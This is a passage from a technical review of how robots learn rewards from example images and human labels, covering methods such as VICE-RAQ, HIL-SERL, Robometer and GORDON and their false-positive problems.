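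MURAL, the full method, learned faster than VICE and often reached a higher success rate. VICE still did worse with a novelty bonus, even in the mazes, where the bonus used exact visit counts. MURAL also beat a method that learns how many steps separate two states, although that method received the true goal. MURAL did as well as or better than a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. The other methods often seemed to be making progress by measures of distance when they were stuck.

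By the end of training, the agent had visited about 70% of the state space, far more than with VICE. Li and colleagues take the unvisited 30% as a sign that the search was directed, since the agent skipped states that did not bring it closer to the examples. An agent can cover 70% of a small maze, but a real robot arm could never try 70% of the possible arrangements of its joints and several books.

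The method performed much worse when it skipped the meta-training and took a single gradient step from an ordinary network. It also performed much worse when the success examples were removed from the CNML data, so that CNML supplied only a novelty bonus, which was added to an ordinary classifier's reward. The second result supports the claim that the examples direct the exploration, and it agrees with Ablett and colleagues' failure to improve SQIL with a novelty bonus.

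Another test used a two-sided maze, with five success examples on the left and five rewarded areas on the right that the examples did not show. The agent first headed left but kept exploring both sides, and eventually settled on the right because those areas were closer. VICE went left and got stuck. Continuing to explore would help someone whose photographs missed an acceptable kind of success, but only if the environment also gave a true reward when the agent found it.

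### Learning from attempts that succeeded

Many robots in 2026 start with a pretrained policy that occasionally completes a new task, and the problem is to learn more from those rare successes. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) do this in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* by comparing whole successful attempts with whole failed ones.

Their method needs a label for every attempt, throughout training, that records whether it succeeded. The simulator provided these labels in the simulated tests, and a person provided them on the real robot. VICE, SQIL, RCE and MURAL don't need these labels, because they get their information about success from the example states alone. Their method also needs some successful attempts to compare, which came from a pretrained policy or from demonstrations.

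Let w⁺(s, a) be how often successful attempts contain action a in state s, and w⁻(s, a) how often failed attempts do. The reward is

r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ clip( log [w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a)] ),

where r_out is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, λ sets the size of the extra reward, and "clip" keeps the logarithm between −β and β. Suppose that holding the book upright in front of a gap makes up 4% of the steps in successful attempts and 1% in failed ones. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.4, so with λ at 0.05, as in the main simulated tests, each such step earns an extra 0.07. If the figures were the other way round, the step would cost 0.07.

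A classifier D trained to tell steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones gives the ratio of the two frequencies directly, as D/(1 − D), by the same algebra as in VICE. But here the positives include every step of a successful attempt, so the agent is rewarded for progress towards the goal as well as for reaching it. New successes also join the positives, so the agent's own correct placements no longer count as failures. To test the effect of such mislabelling, Tsao and colleagues mixed successful attempts into the negatives on one simulated task. The more they mixed in, the more slowly the agent learned.

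They also prove that the extra reward doesn't change the goal when the same action in the same state always has the same result. In such an environment, a step can appear in a successful attempt only if success is still possible after it. Every step taken from a dead end therefore earns the minimum, −λβ. A route to success earns at least that minimum at each step plus 1 at the end, so it always scores higher. The proof doesn't cover environments with random outcomes, where a step that led to success once may not do so again.

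In the exact-count version used in the proof, a step the agent has never tried also earns the minimum reward, whereas CNML would give an unvisited state one half. Success visitation matching therefore helps a robot repeat and extend what has worked, but gives it little reason to look for a first success.

The main tests used 16 tasks in three simulated kitchens from the LIBERO benchmark, with three training runs per task. The pretrained policy succeeded between 1% and 55% of the time, and the researchers recorded 20 of its attempts before training. (At a 1% success rate, the chance of any success in 20 attempts is only about 18%, so on the hardest tasks the classifier may have started with no positive examples.) The researchers tried two ways of fine-tuning the policy. With both, the average success rate ended above 80% in each kitchen, and the robot learned faster than with the success signal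 alone. The method also beat a novelty bonus and a variant that kept the first successes as its only positive examples. In a second simulator, it reached about 90% success on three tasks of moving an object from a counter to a cabinet, while the alternatives made no progress.

On a real robot arm, the tasks were putting a toy corn cob in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With the new reward, the robot reached a success rate above 80% on all three, measured over 20 attempts. With only the success signal, it failed to improve on the pot and drawer tasks.

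On two other simulated tasks, training began from 200 demonstrations instead of a pretrained policy. The robot did much better with the new reward than with the success signal alone, but only about as well as with ordinary adversarial imitation, which used the demonstrations and ignored the success signal. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the new reward was nearly the same as the imitation reward because the new policy started with no successes of its own. They also write that their approach does much better than VICE and MURAL, but they list neither in their comparisons.

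*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* describes a reward model trained with the same kind of label. The model learns to predict the label at the end of an attempt. At each earlier moment, it learns to predict its own estimate from one observation later, so the final result informs the earlier estimates. The reward is the estimated probability of success minus 1, because a positive reward at every step could encourage the robot to take longer. With 6,400 practice attempts, this raised average success by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points on four sets of LIBERO tasks. On the set with the longest tasks, the gain was 10.8 points, while training on the labels alone lowered success by 1.4 points. On real robots, updating the reward model as the policy changed gave success rates 8 to 12 points higher than using a fixed model trained on the same data.

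A success classifier like *PAKT*'s could label the attempts, so nobody would have to judge each one. But a false positive would then affect more than one state. If the classifier mistook a covered camera for a shelved book, it would label the whole attempt a success, and the robot would earn extra reward at each step towards covering the camera. Tsao and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that the policy maximises whatever success signal it receives.

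## Adding human labels during training

False positives cause harm while the robot is practising, which is also when a person can catch them. Singh and colleagues ask the person to label only a few chosen states, because labelling every state would mean giving the reward by hand tens of thousands of times. They call this method RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries), and adding it to VICE gives their full method, VICE-RAQ.

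### Which states to ask about

At fixed intervals, RAQ goes through the states the robot has visited since the last question and picks the one the classifier rates most likely to be a success:

k = argmax log p(success | sₜ), over all steps t since the last question.

The person looks at that image and answers yes or no. The system then adds the labeled image to the training data, trains the classifier a little more, and continues practicing.

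In *active learning*, where an algorithm chooses which data a person should label, the usual rule is instead to pick the item the classifier is least sure about. *Autonomously Learning to Visually Detect Where Manipulation Will Succeed* (2012), for example, used the data point closest to the classifier's decision boundary. That makes sense if the classifier has to be accurate everywhere, but Singh and colleagues found that an uncertainty rule worked poorly for rewards, where the main aim is to get rid of false positives.

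Suppose the bookshelf robot has visited these three states since the last question.

| State | Classifier output | Reward (log of the output) |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper covering the camera | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Book halfway into a gap | 0.50 | −0.7 |
| Book in mid-air | 0.01 | −4.6 |

An uncertainty rule would select the book halfway into the gap for labeling. The label would improve the classifier, but covering the camera would still earn the most reward, so the policy would keep doing it. RAQ selects the covered camera straight away. Because the policy is trained to reach high outputs, any false positive it exploits will soon have the highest output and be selected for labeling. Most other failures already have low outputs and do no harm.

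If the highest-ranked state is a real success, the person's label is still useful because it adds an example from the robot's own attempts, which may look different from the placements the person photographed.

The rule is much worse at finding successes that the classifier has missed. If the robot slid the book into a third gap that appears in none of the photographs, and the classifier's output there was 0.05, some other state would almost always score higher, so the person would almost never be asked about that gap.

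*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) proves that a learner can learn a task with a yes-or-no reward by asking about H × d² questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an attempt, and d measures how complicated the reward rule might be. The number of questions therefore need not grow in proportion to the amount of practice. The proof is for a different way of choosing questions, so it doesn't guarantee anything about RAQ.

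### Making VICE practical on a robot

The original VICE learned only from data collected by its current policy and needed millions of steps. Singh and colleagues replaced its learning algorithm with soft actor-critic, an *off-policy* algorithm that stores all steps in a *replay buffer* and can learn from each one many times, even after the policy has changed. The classifier's negative examples also come from this buffer. Older policies produced many of them, so in theory they should be reweighted to match the current policy. Singh and colleagues left out the weights because earlier adversarial imitation methods had worked without them.

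The buffer also keeps old negatives, so the classifier continues to train on tricks the policy no longer uses. The algorithm computes each reward when it draws a step from the buffer, not when it stores the step, so correcting the classifier also changes the rewards for past experience.

The second change, mentioned earlier, is to sample the missing actions for the success photographs from the current policy. Singh and colleagues argue that this gives the same final result as using real actions, because the policy should match the expert's by the time training converges. Until then, the method is an approximation.

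The third change is *mixup*, the blending of training pairs already mentioned as a way to smooth a classifier's output. It mixes two images, s₁ and s₂, and their labels, y₁ and y₂, in the same proportion:

s = λs₁ + (1 − λ)s₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. In simulation, mixup helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball, but it made pushing slightly worse.

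VICE-RAQ also handles the answers differently from RAQ. A "yes" adds the state to the success examples, but a "no" adds nothing, because VICE already treats every visited state as a negative. The questions therefore supply new successes, while the automatic negatives deal with the false positives.

A confirmed success also remains in the buffer as a negative, but this matters little. It might be one of 81 examples and one of 10,000 states in the buffer. If the classifier sees equal numbers from each set, the formula for the ideal output gives (1/81) / (1/81 + 1/10,000), or about 0.99. (This leaves out VICE's term for the policy's actions.)

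### Three tasks on a real arm

Singh and colleagues tested the method on the bookshelf task, on draping a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and on pushing a mug until it stood completely on a coaster. Each task had 80 success images.

| Task | Steps of practice | Time | Questions | Share of states labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 6,200 | 90 minutes | 25 | 0.40% |
| Draping | 25,000 | 4 hours | 50 | 0.20% |
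| Bookshelf | 19,000 | 3 hours | 75 | 0.39% |

The person answered one question every two to five minutes. Including the original photographs, each task took between 105 and 155 labelled images.

The comparison covered VICE-RAQ, each of its two parts alone, and a frozen classifier. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | VICE-RAQ | Questions alone (RAQ) | Off-policy VICE alone | Frozen classifier |
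|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bookshelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The frozen classifier failed on all three tasks, so some correction during training was essential. Either kind of correction was enough for draping, so that task gives little evidence about which works better. On the other two tasks, the robot never shelved the book with questions alone and never got the mug onto the coaster with VICE alone. These different failures suggest that human labels and automatic negatives serve different purposes. With questions alone, the classifier gets only one correction every 250 steps, so new false positives can easily appear in between. VICE uses every state the robot visits to correct the classifier, but its only examples of success are the original 80 images.

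Ten trials are too few to measure these differences well. A policy that succeeds in all ten could have a true success rate as low as about 70%, one that succeeds in six could have a rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and one that never succeeds could have a rate as high as about 30%. Even if VICE and VICE-RAQ had produced equally good bookshelf policies, a split as uneven as ten successes against six would occur about 9% of the time.

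The trials also test a finished policy, so they don't show how often training would produce a good one. The simulated experiments are more informative because Singh and colleagues trained each method five times per task, starting from ten success images. On door opening, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% across all five runs, while RAQ and VICE each succeeded in some runs and failed in others. VICE-RAQ also did best at picking up the ball. But VICE alone solved simulated pushing in every run. Its 0% score on the real version may therefore be due to the short real-world training or an unlucky run, rather than a general inability to learn pushing without labels.

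### Classifiers trained before practice

Since then, researchers have often put more work into the classifier before the robot begins practicing. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely followed example, HIL-SERL. An operator steers the robot through the task about ten times and clicks a button when the task is done. This gives roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure in about five minutes. If the classifier makes mistakes, the operator can record more examples of the states it got wrong. The classifier's accuracy on test images was between 95% and 99%, depending on the task.

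*PAKT*, from September 2026, follows the same plan with its larger set of frames and staged near misses. It uses an image network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, keeps it frozen, and trains only a small part on top to recognise success. Each of the four assembly tasks has its own classifier, because a seated memory module and a peg in a hole look too different to share one.

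| | VICE-RAQ | HIL-SERL | *PAKT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success images before practice | 80 | About 200 | About 1,500 |
| Failure images before practice | None | About 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Classifier during practice | Keeps training | Trained beforehand | Frozen |
| Person's work during practice | 25 to 75 yes-or-no answers | Taking over the robot when needed | Taking over the robot when needed |

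HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on every individual task, including inserting a memory module, assembling furniture panels and fitting a timing belt. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the belt took 6. 100 successful trials are much stronger evidence of reliability than ten, but they don't show that a frozen classifier is safe by itself, because human demonstrations kept these robots near sensible behaviour, where they were less likely to encounter strange false positives.

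### Where to set the threshold

With the logarithmic reward, covering the camera can earn slightly more than a real success, so the robot can gain by leaving a success to cover the camera. *PAKT*'s threshold of 0.85 removes this incentive by giving both a reward of 1. The robot may still cover the camera if that is quicker than completing the task.

A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but misses more real successes. The invented figures below illustrate this for an attempt of 150 steps, the limit for three of *PAKT*'s tasks. The last column assumes that errors in different frames are independent.

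| Threshold | Share of success frames rewarded | Share of failure frames rewarded | Chance that a failed attempt earns a false reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 99% | 1 in 200 | 53% |
| 0.85 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.7% |

False positives usually do more harm than missed successes, because the policy learns to repeat them. Missed successes mostly slow learning, unless they follow a pattern. If books in the left gap score 0.995 and books in the darker right gap score 0.97, a threshold of 0.99 rewards only the left gap. The robot will learn to use that gap every time, which defeats the purpose of supplying examples of both.

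As another safeguard, *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the automatic reward only after the output has stayed above a high threshold for a set number of consecutive frames. This filters out brief errors, but not lasting ones such as those caused by a covered camera. It also delays the reward for real successes, and a success that lasts only a moment may earn no reward.

*EvoHIL* keeps training its classifier during practice. The operator confirms successes as they happen, and the confirmed frames become positives. Every other frame becomes a provisional negative, even if the classifier has just rewarded it, so the classifier's false positives never become examples of success. A new version of the classifier replaces the old one only after passing an accuracy check on held-out frames. Unlike VICE-RAQ, *EvoHIL* does not recalculate rewards already in the replay buffer.

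As with VICE, some real successes end up among the negatives. The operator may confirm late or forget, or the classifier may end the attempt first. The classifier therefore learns

P(confirmed | s) = q(s) × P(success | s),

where q(s) is the chance that the operator confirms a success in state s. If q is the same everywhere, the states keep their correct order. But suppose the arm blocks the operator's view of the right gap, and the operator confirms 90% of successes on the left and 45% on the right. The right gap will then look half as good.

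Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested the system on six tasks with changes in lighting. After each change, the updated classifier came to agree again with the operator's confirmations, while a fixed classifier continued to match them poorly. They measured agreement with these confirmations, so they couldn't detect successes that the operator overlooked.

### Labels and takeovers

In HIL-SERL and *PAKT*, the person's main job during practice is to take over the robot when it gets stuck or is about to do something unsafe. Taking over shows the robot what to do from a state it has reached, but it doesn't change the classifier, whereas a yes-or-no label of whether a state counts as success can correct the reward.

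HIL-SERL keeps two stores of data, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's own practice, and takes half of every training batch from each. Steps from a takeover go into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Takeovers therefore add to the 20 to 30 demonstrations the robot starts with.

Luo and colleagues measured how much this help matters on three tasks.

| Human help | Memory module | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
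|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or takeovers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every one of these tasks needed human examples of the movement in addition to a success classifier. Success on the two assembly tasks, where the robot has to react to small errors as they occur, also depended on takeovers. Takeovers mattered less for flipping, which is a single fast movement that is hard for a person to correct partway through.

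Takeovers can also mislead the robot. If the operator often takes over for long stretches and finishes the task, the value function starts to treat the poor states before the takeover as close to success. Luo and colleagues found that this could make training unstable, and they advise short, specific corrections. In *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have the robot learn from an attempt containing takeovers only if the attempt succeeded. This keeps failed corrections out of the training data, but it depends on judging the outcome correctly.

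For one task, Luo and colleagues had a person label the result of every attempt instead of using the classifier. The robot had to whip a block out of a Jenga tower without knocking the tower over. Each attempt lasted 20 steps and training took 10,000 steps, so the person gave about 500 labels in an hour and a quarter. That is many more than the 75 used for the bookshelf task, but manageable when each attempt takes two seconds and has an obvious result.

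Taking over the robot usually demands more of a person than labeling does. *PAKT* reduces the effort by letting the operator push the arm directly instead of steering it with a 3D mouse. With the same motion controller, this cut the paper's measure of total intervention by 34% to 64%. All the figures come from one trained operator, and only the memory-module task was repeated, with five training runs per method. Even with this interface, the operator must be able to do the task through the robot, a skill that answering VICE-RAQ's questions doesn't require.

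## Using data from other tasks when there are only a few examples

A person has to spend time on labels and takeovers for every new task, although much of what a model learns from them is the same each time. For example, the lighting and the arm's position don't affect whether a book is on a shelf or a mug is on a coaster. If a model has learned this from earlier tasks, a person can provide fewer labels and takeovers for the next one.

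### Inferring a goal from five images

*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) used only five images of success for each new task, and none of failure. An ordinary classifier would learn nothing useful from these, because it could get a perfect score by labeling every image a success.

Their solution was meta-learning, which Li and colleagues later used to speed up their reward calculation. It needs data from many earlier tasks, each with labelled successes and failures. Training repeats four steps:

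1. Choose an earlier task and draw a few of its success images.
2. Starting from shared weights θ, take a step of gradient descent on those successes alone to get new weights θ′.
3. Use θ′ to classify other images from the same task, including failures.
4. Adjust θ to reduce the errors made in step 3.

For a new task, the system runs only step 2, using the five images. That step uses no failures, but failures from earlier tasks have already shaped θ. During training, if a step on the successes raised the output for every image, the classifier would misclassify the failures in step 3, so training favours starting weights from which the step raises the output mainly for images that share the relevant feature.

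The reward equals the classifier's output when the output is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues set the threshold using separate validation tasks, to limit the effect of false positives.

"A few examples" describes only the new task. The earlier tasks needed thousands of images.

| Setting | Earlier tasks | Labelled images per earlier task | Different images in total |
|---|---|---|---|
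| Arranging two objects with a real arm | 122 | About 25 successes and 45 failures | 5,490 |
| Shaping a simulated rope | 360 | 30 successes, with failures taken from other tasks and a shared pool | 11,800 |
| Finding an object in a simulated 3D room | 100 | 50 successes and 50 failures, plus shared failures | 10,200 |

In the rope experiment, the robot had to reproduce 30 new shapes. The median distance between the rope's beads and their target positions was 0.27 with the learned classifier, 0.54 with a reward based on pixel differences from the nearest example, and 0.16 with a reward based on the true bead positions. In the 3D room, the agent reached the right object in 77.8% of 45 trials with the learned classifier, compared with 33.0% with pixel differences.

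Xie and colleagues tested the real arm on 20 tasks, using objects absent from the training data. The arm succeeded far more often with the classifier than with either of two measures of image similarity. In the cases they illustrate, those measures led the arm to copy its pose in the success image instead of moving the objects. The arm chose its movements by planning with a video-prediction model, so this part of the study did not test reinforcement learning. About half of the failures on single tasks came from the planner or the video model rather than the classifier.

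### What the earlier tasks must have in common with the new one

Xie and colleagues expect data from other tasks to help little when each task involves an unrelated visual concept. Their method works because many goals depend on the same kinds of relation, such as one object being to the left of another or inside a container.

The earlier tasks also determine what the classifier ignores. In the rope data, the researchers varied the rope's colour and its place on the table, because only its shape mattered. If a person then supplies five images of a straight rope in the left corner, the classifier will probably accept a straight rope anywhere, since position was irrelevant in all 360 earlier tasks. This helps a person who only cares about shape, but someone who wants the rope in the corner has no good way to specify that with five images.

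Unfamiliar surroundings also caused failures, and the most common one on the real arm involved extra objects of a kind the classifier had not seen.

The classifier also stays fixed once it has adapted, so a policy can exploit it. On most of the rope tasks that went badly, the learning algorithm received a high reward without producing the right shape. Xie and colleagues suggest collecting new negative examples during practice, as VICE does.

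### Scoring a video against an instruction

The instruction-based reward models of 2026 are trained on far more varied data. Each starts as a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and is then trained further on recordings of robots.

Lee and Wagenmaker trained their RoboReward models on 45,072 scored examples. Each model takes a video of an attempt and the instruction, and scores the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (everything done). They chose a five-point scale after finding that policies in simulation learned much better from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure.

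Many of the recordings came from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of successful demonstrations. To create examples of failure, the researchers kept the videos and changed the instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so the task was only partly done. Other recordings came from RoboArena, where people had scored robots' real successes and failures.

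Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points, though it hardly changed on the RoboArena recordings alone. Real failures from one type of robot were apparently enough for the model to judge that robot but not others.

The larger model had an average error of 0.67 points on 2,831 human-checked test examples, slightly lower than the 0.69 of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. All the general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

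The researchers then used the larger model's scores as the reward on a real arm. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging every attempt | 75% | 90% |

Neither task appeared in the training data, and nobody supplied an example of either.

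### When the robot handles the wrong object

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious weakness in RoboReward. The robot had to take a bowl from a dish rack on a cluttered table and put it on the table. The reward model also determined when an attempt had succeeded and should end. RoboReward often gave the full 5 points when the robot was handling a different object, which ended the attempt and rewarded the mistake.

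| Reward model | Real successes it detected | False positives | Success rate before practice | Success rate after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 20% | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 20% | 85% |

Of the 51 attempts that RoboReward marked as successes, 88% were failures. In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often marked attempts as successes when the corn had fallen beside the pot. The success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward and rose to 70% with Robometer.

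These counts come from one task and leave out any successes the models missed. The comparison also puts RoboReward at a disadvantage, because Liang and colleagues used its smaller version and had it score unfinished attempts, although Lee and Wagenmaker designed it to score finished ones. Scoring an attempt more often also creates more chances for a false positive. Even so, 45 errors on a plainly worded task are too many to blame on the test alone, especially since RoboReward's training included mismatched instructions.

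Robometer was trained on about a million recordings from people and 21 types of robot. It takes an instruction and eight frames of video. For each frame, it estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and the probability of success.

For a successful demonstration, the training target is simple: frame t out of T has a progress of t/T. A failed attempt has no such obvious target. If a robot carries a book most of the way to the shelf and drops it, people may disagree about whether its progress is 0.1 or 0.5, but they will agree that a successful attempt was better. Liang and colleagues therefore also train the model to compare two videos and predict which one better fulfils the instruction. They use three kinds of pair:

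- a better and a worse attempt at the same task, such as a success and a failure
- a video that matches the instruction and one of a different task, which gets a progress of 0
- a normal video and one that partly runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work

Kendall's τ measured how well each version of the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

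| Training | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Progress targets only | 0.31 |
| Progress targets and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.54 |
| Progress targets and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 |
| RoboReward, smaller version | 0.50 |
| Robometer's method on RoboReward's data | 0.55 |

With progress targets alone, training on the much larger collection gave a worse ranking than training on RoboReward's 45,072 examples. Even a million recordings are of limited use if the model isn't trained to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. The last two rows suggest that Robometer's advantage comes partly from its training method and more from the extra data.

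Robometer cannot measure contact forces or how firmly a gripper holds an object, and Liang and colleagues expect it to miss rare kinds of failure. A policy trained on its rewards for long enough may find those errors. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found a similar problem in three other reward models, including the Dopamine model described below. All three gave high scores to behaviour that people rejected.

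### Adding a picture of the goal

For the bookshelf task, the instruction "Put the book in any free gap" covers both gaps in seven words, while Singh and colleagues needed a set of photographs to show that either gap was acceptable. But when Liang and colleagues gave Robometer a short instruction for making coffee, its progress estimate stalled or fell during a successful attempt. With a detailed instruction, the estimate rose steadily.

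A goal image is another way to add detail. The Dopamine model from *Robo-Dopamine* takes an instruction, images of the starting state and the goal, and images from before and after a movement. It outputs a *hop*, which is the fraction of the remaining progress that the robot gained or, if it moved backward, the fraction of its earlier progress that it lost, written as a negative number. If progress rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the hop is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and if it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the hop is −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. Progress calculated from successive hops always stays between 0 and 1.

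The model averages three estimates of current progress. The first adds the latest hop to the previous estimate, the second compares the current image with the starting image, and the third compares the current image with the goal image. The third is the most sensitive near the end of the task, when small differences matter most.

An optional check compares the estimate based on the start with the one based on the goal. If the two estimates for a covered camera were 0.9 and 0.2, the system would largely ignore the new estimate. The check doesn't help when both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

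Dopamine may still have the main problem with a single goal image. In training, the goal image was the last frame of the same recording, so the model may have learned to rely on a close match between the image and the finished scene. Someone who supplied a picture of a book in the left-hand gap would need to test whether the model also accepts a book in the right-hand gap. Liang and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much a goal image helps, because they ran Dopamine without one.

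For new or very precise tasks, the researchers also train the model on one complete demonstration. After this training, a real robot's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of practice.

### Distance to an average goal

Another way to use pictures of finished states is to turn each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the scene, and reward the robot for reaching states whose embeddings are close to the average. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) does this with 25 demonstration videos for most tasks and 100 for one. It learns each task separately, without data from other tasks, so it shows how much the pretrained models reduce the need for task-specific data.

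GORDON represents each video frame by the objects in it, their positions and the distances between them. It leaves out the robot, so the arm's pose cannot affect the reward. A network φ turns this description into an embedding, and training gives similar embeddings to moments at the same stage of different videos. With K videos, the goal embedding and the reward are

z = (1/K) × Σ φ(final frame of video k) and r(s) = −‖φ(s) − z‖,

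where ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance.

Suppose the embedding of a shelved book is just its sideways position and height in centimetres. The finished examples all use one gap, and their average is (0, 0). A properly shelved book 1 centimetre to the left of the average gets a reward of −1. A book in the middle of the gap but caught on the edge of the shelf, half a centimetre too high, gets −0.5. The failed attempt gets the higher reward because the distance counts a harmless sideways difference as much as a harmful difference in height.

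The average also causes a problem when there are two gaps. If they are 60 centimetres apart and the examples use both equally, the average lies halfway between them, where other books already stand. A book shelved in either gap is 30 centimetres from this point, but a book lying on top of the others, 20 centimetres above this point, is closer. Measuring the distance to the nearest example avoids this problem, and Xie and colleagues did this for the image distances they tested.

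Protopapa and colleagues deal with near misses by training a small success classifier on the embeddings. The last 3% of each video counts as success and the rest as failure. When the classifier's output passes a threshold, the robot receives a bonus of 5. In the one-gap example, the shelved book would earn 4 and the caught book would still earn −0.5. In the two-gap example, a bonus of 5 would be too small, since the shelved book would still earn less (−25) than the book on top (−20).

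The bonus made a large difference when a simulated robot had to put two shoes in a box. GORDON divided the task into three stages and trained a policy for each.

| Reward | Opening the box | First shoe | Second shoe | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 86% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance and classifier bonus | 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Distance was nearly enough for opening the box, but almost useless for placing the shoes precisely. A bonus based on the simulator's true success signal gave 58% on the whole task, but its five runs varied too much to show that the learned bonus is better. GORDON averaged 74% over four long tasks. The simulator supplied the identities and positions of all objects, which a real robot would have to get from its cameras.

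### Choosing between a pretrained judge and a small classifier

The table compares what each method needs for a new task.

| Method | Data from other tasks | Data for the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 100 to 360 related tasks | 5 success images |
| RoboReward | 45,072 scored examples | An instruction |
| Robometer | About 1 million recordings | An instruction |
| Dopamine | Over 100,000 recordings | An instruction, a goal image and usually one demonstration |
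| GORDON | None | 25 to 100 demonstration videos |
| HIL-SERL's classifier | None beyond general image training | About 200 success and 1,000 failure images |

For one precise task with a fixed camera, a small classifier is usually a better choice than a general model. An operator can quickly collect training images that include the near misses that matter. General models have little training on such fine differences, and a person can't easily describe a half-millimetre misalignment in an instruction.

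When a robot has to learn many tasks, a pretrained judge makes more sense than collecting images for each one, provided that the outcomes are easy to describe and see. At HIL-SERL's five minutes per task, collecting images for the 350 tasks in Dopamine's training data would take 29 hours, and a new camera position could mean collecting them again. It is still worth checking the judge's scores on a few failures from the actual scene, including one with the wrong object, before using those scores to train a policy.

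A pretrained judge is also safer if the robot can already do the task occasionally. In the real-robot tests of RoboReward and Robometer, the policies started with success rates between 5% and 20%. An untrained policy visits much stranger states. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarding DINO* that a reward learned from demonstrations is undefined in states the demonstrations don't cover. They trained their model on 24 simulated tasks with known rewards and included random behaviour in the data. This gives the model correct targets for the states that random behaviour reaches, but it requires the hand-written rewards that examples are meant to replace.

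A team can also adapt a pretrained judge to its own robots. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on about 10,700 recordings, most of them failures, and its ranking score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The original vision-language model scored only 0.07 after the same training, so the earlier reward training was essential. Because this takes far more data than a handful of examples, it suits a laboratory with many stored attempts better than a person filming a few demonstrations.

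With only a few hundred images, it is more practical to let the pretrained model estimate progress and a small classifier decide when the task is done. *Robo-Dopamine* converts progress into extra reward in a way that, in theory, doesn't change which policy is best, so an error in the progress estimate can slow learning without changing the goal. This guarantee doesn't cover the success signal, so near misses and human checking are most valuable there. GORDON's results with the shoes support this division of work, although both of its parts learned from videos of the same task.

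## Using examples to return to a starting state between attempts

A robot that has just put a book on a shelf can't practise shelving it again until the book is back in its gripper. A better reward, whether it comes from a small classifier or a large pretrained model, doesn't solve this problem. In a simulator, a reset takes one command. On a real robot, a person has to do it, or a laboratory has to build something that does. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) mentions an earlier experiment in which a second robot picked up the balls that the first one dropped.

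Trial and error needs so many attempts that resetting by hand between them takes up a lot of a person's time. Liu and colleagues' simulated arm made an average of 9,329 attempts before it first moved a block to the right place. At ten seconds per reset, a person would spend 26 hours putting the block back. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Leave no Trace* that having the robot stop completely until somebody resets it is often a bigger problem than slow data collection.

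### Why the robot can't simply carry on

The simplest option is to let the robot start each attempt wherever the last one ended. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues tried this in a simulated task where the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Once the ball was in the cup, the agent earned the highest reward by keeping it there, so it stopped practising the catch. When they tested the agent with the ball hanging below the cup, it failed.

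Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated three-fingered hand that had to move an object to a particular position and angle. A policy that received the object's coordinates seemed to succeed during training because it kept the object close to the goal, but it did very badly from other starting positions. A policy that received camera images instead didn't do well even during training. They point out that resets also show the agent which states it will have to succeed from.

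The robot therefore needs a way to take the book off the shelf and return it to a starting position. Examples can specify this task too. Photographs of shelved books define the task for a *forward policy*, and photographs of the book in its starting position define the task for a *backward policy*. The two policies take turns, each starting from where the other stopped. In principle, any of the methods above for learning from success examples can train both. The main choice is which states the backward policy should return to.

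### Returning to one starting state

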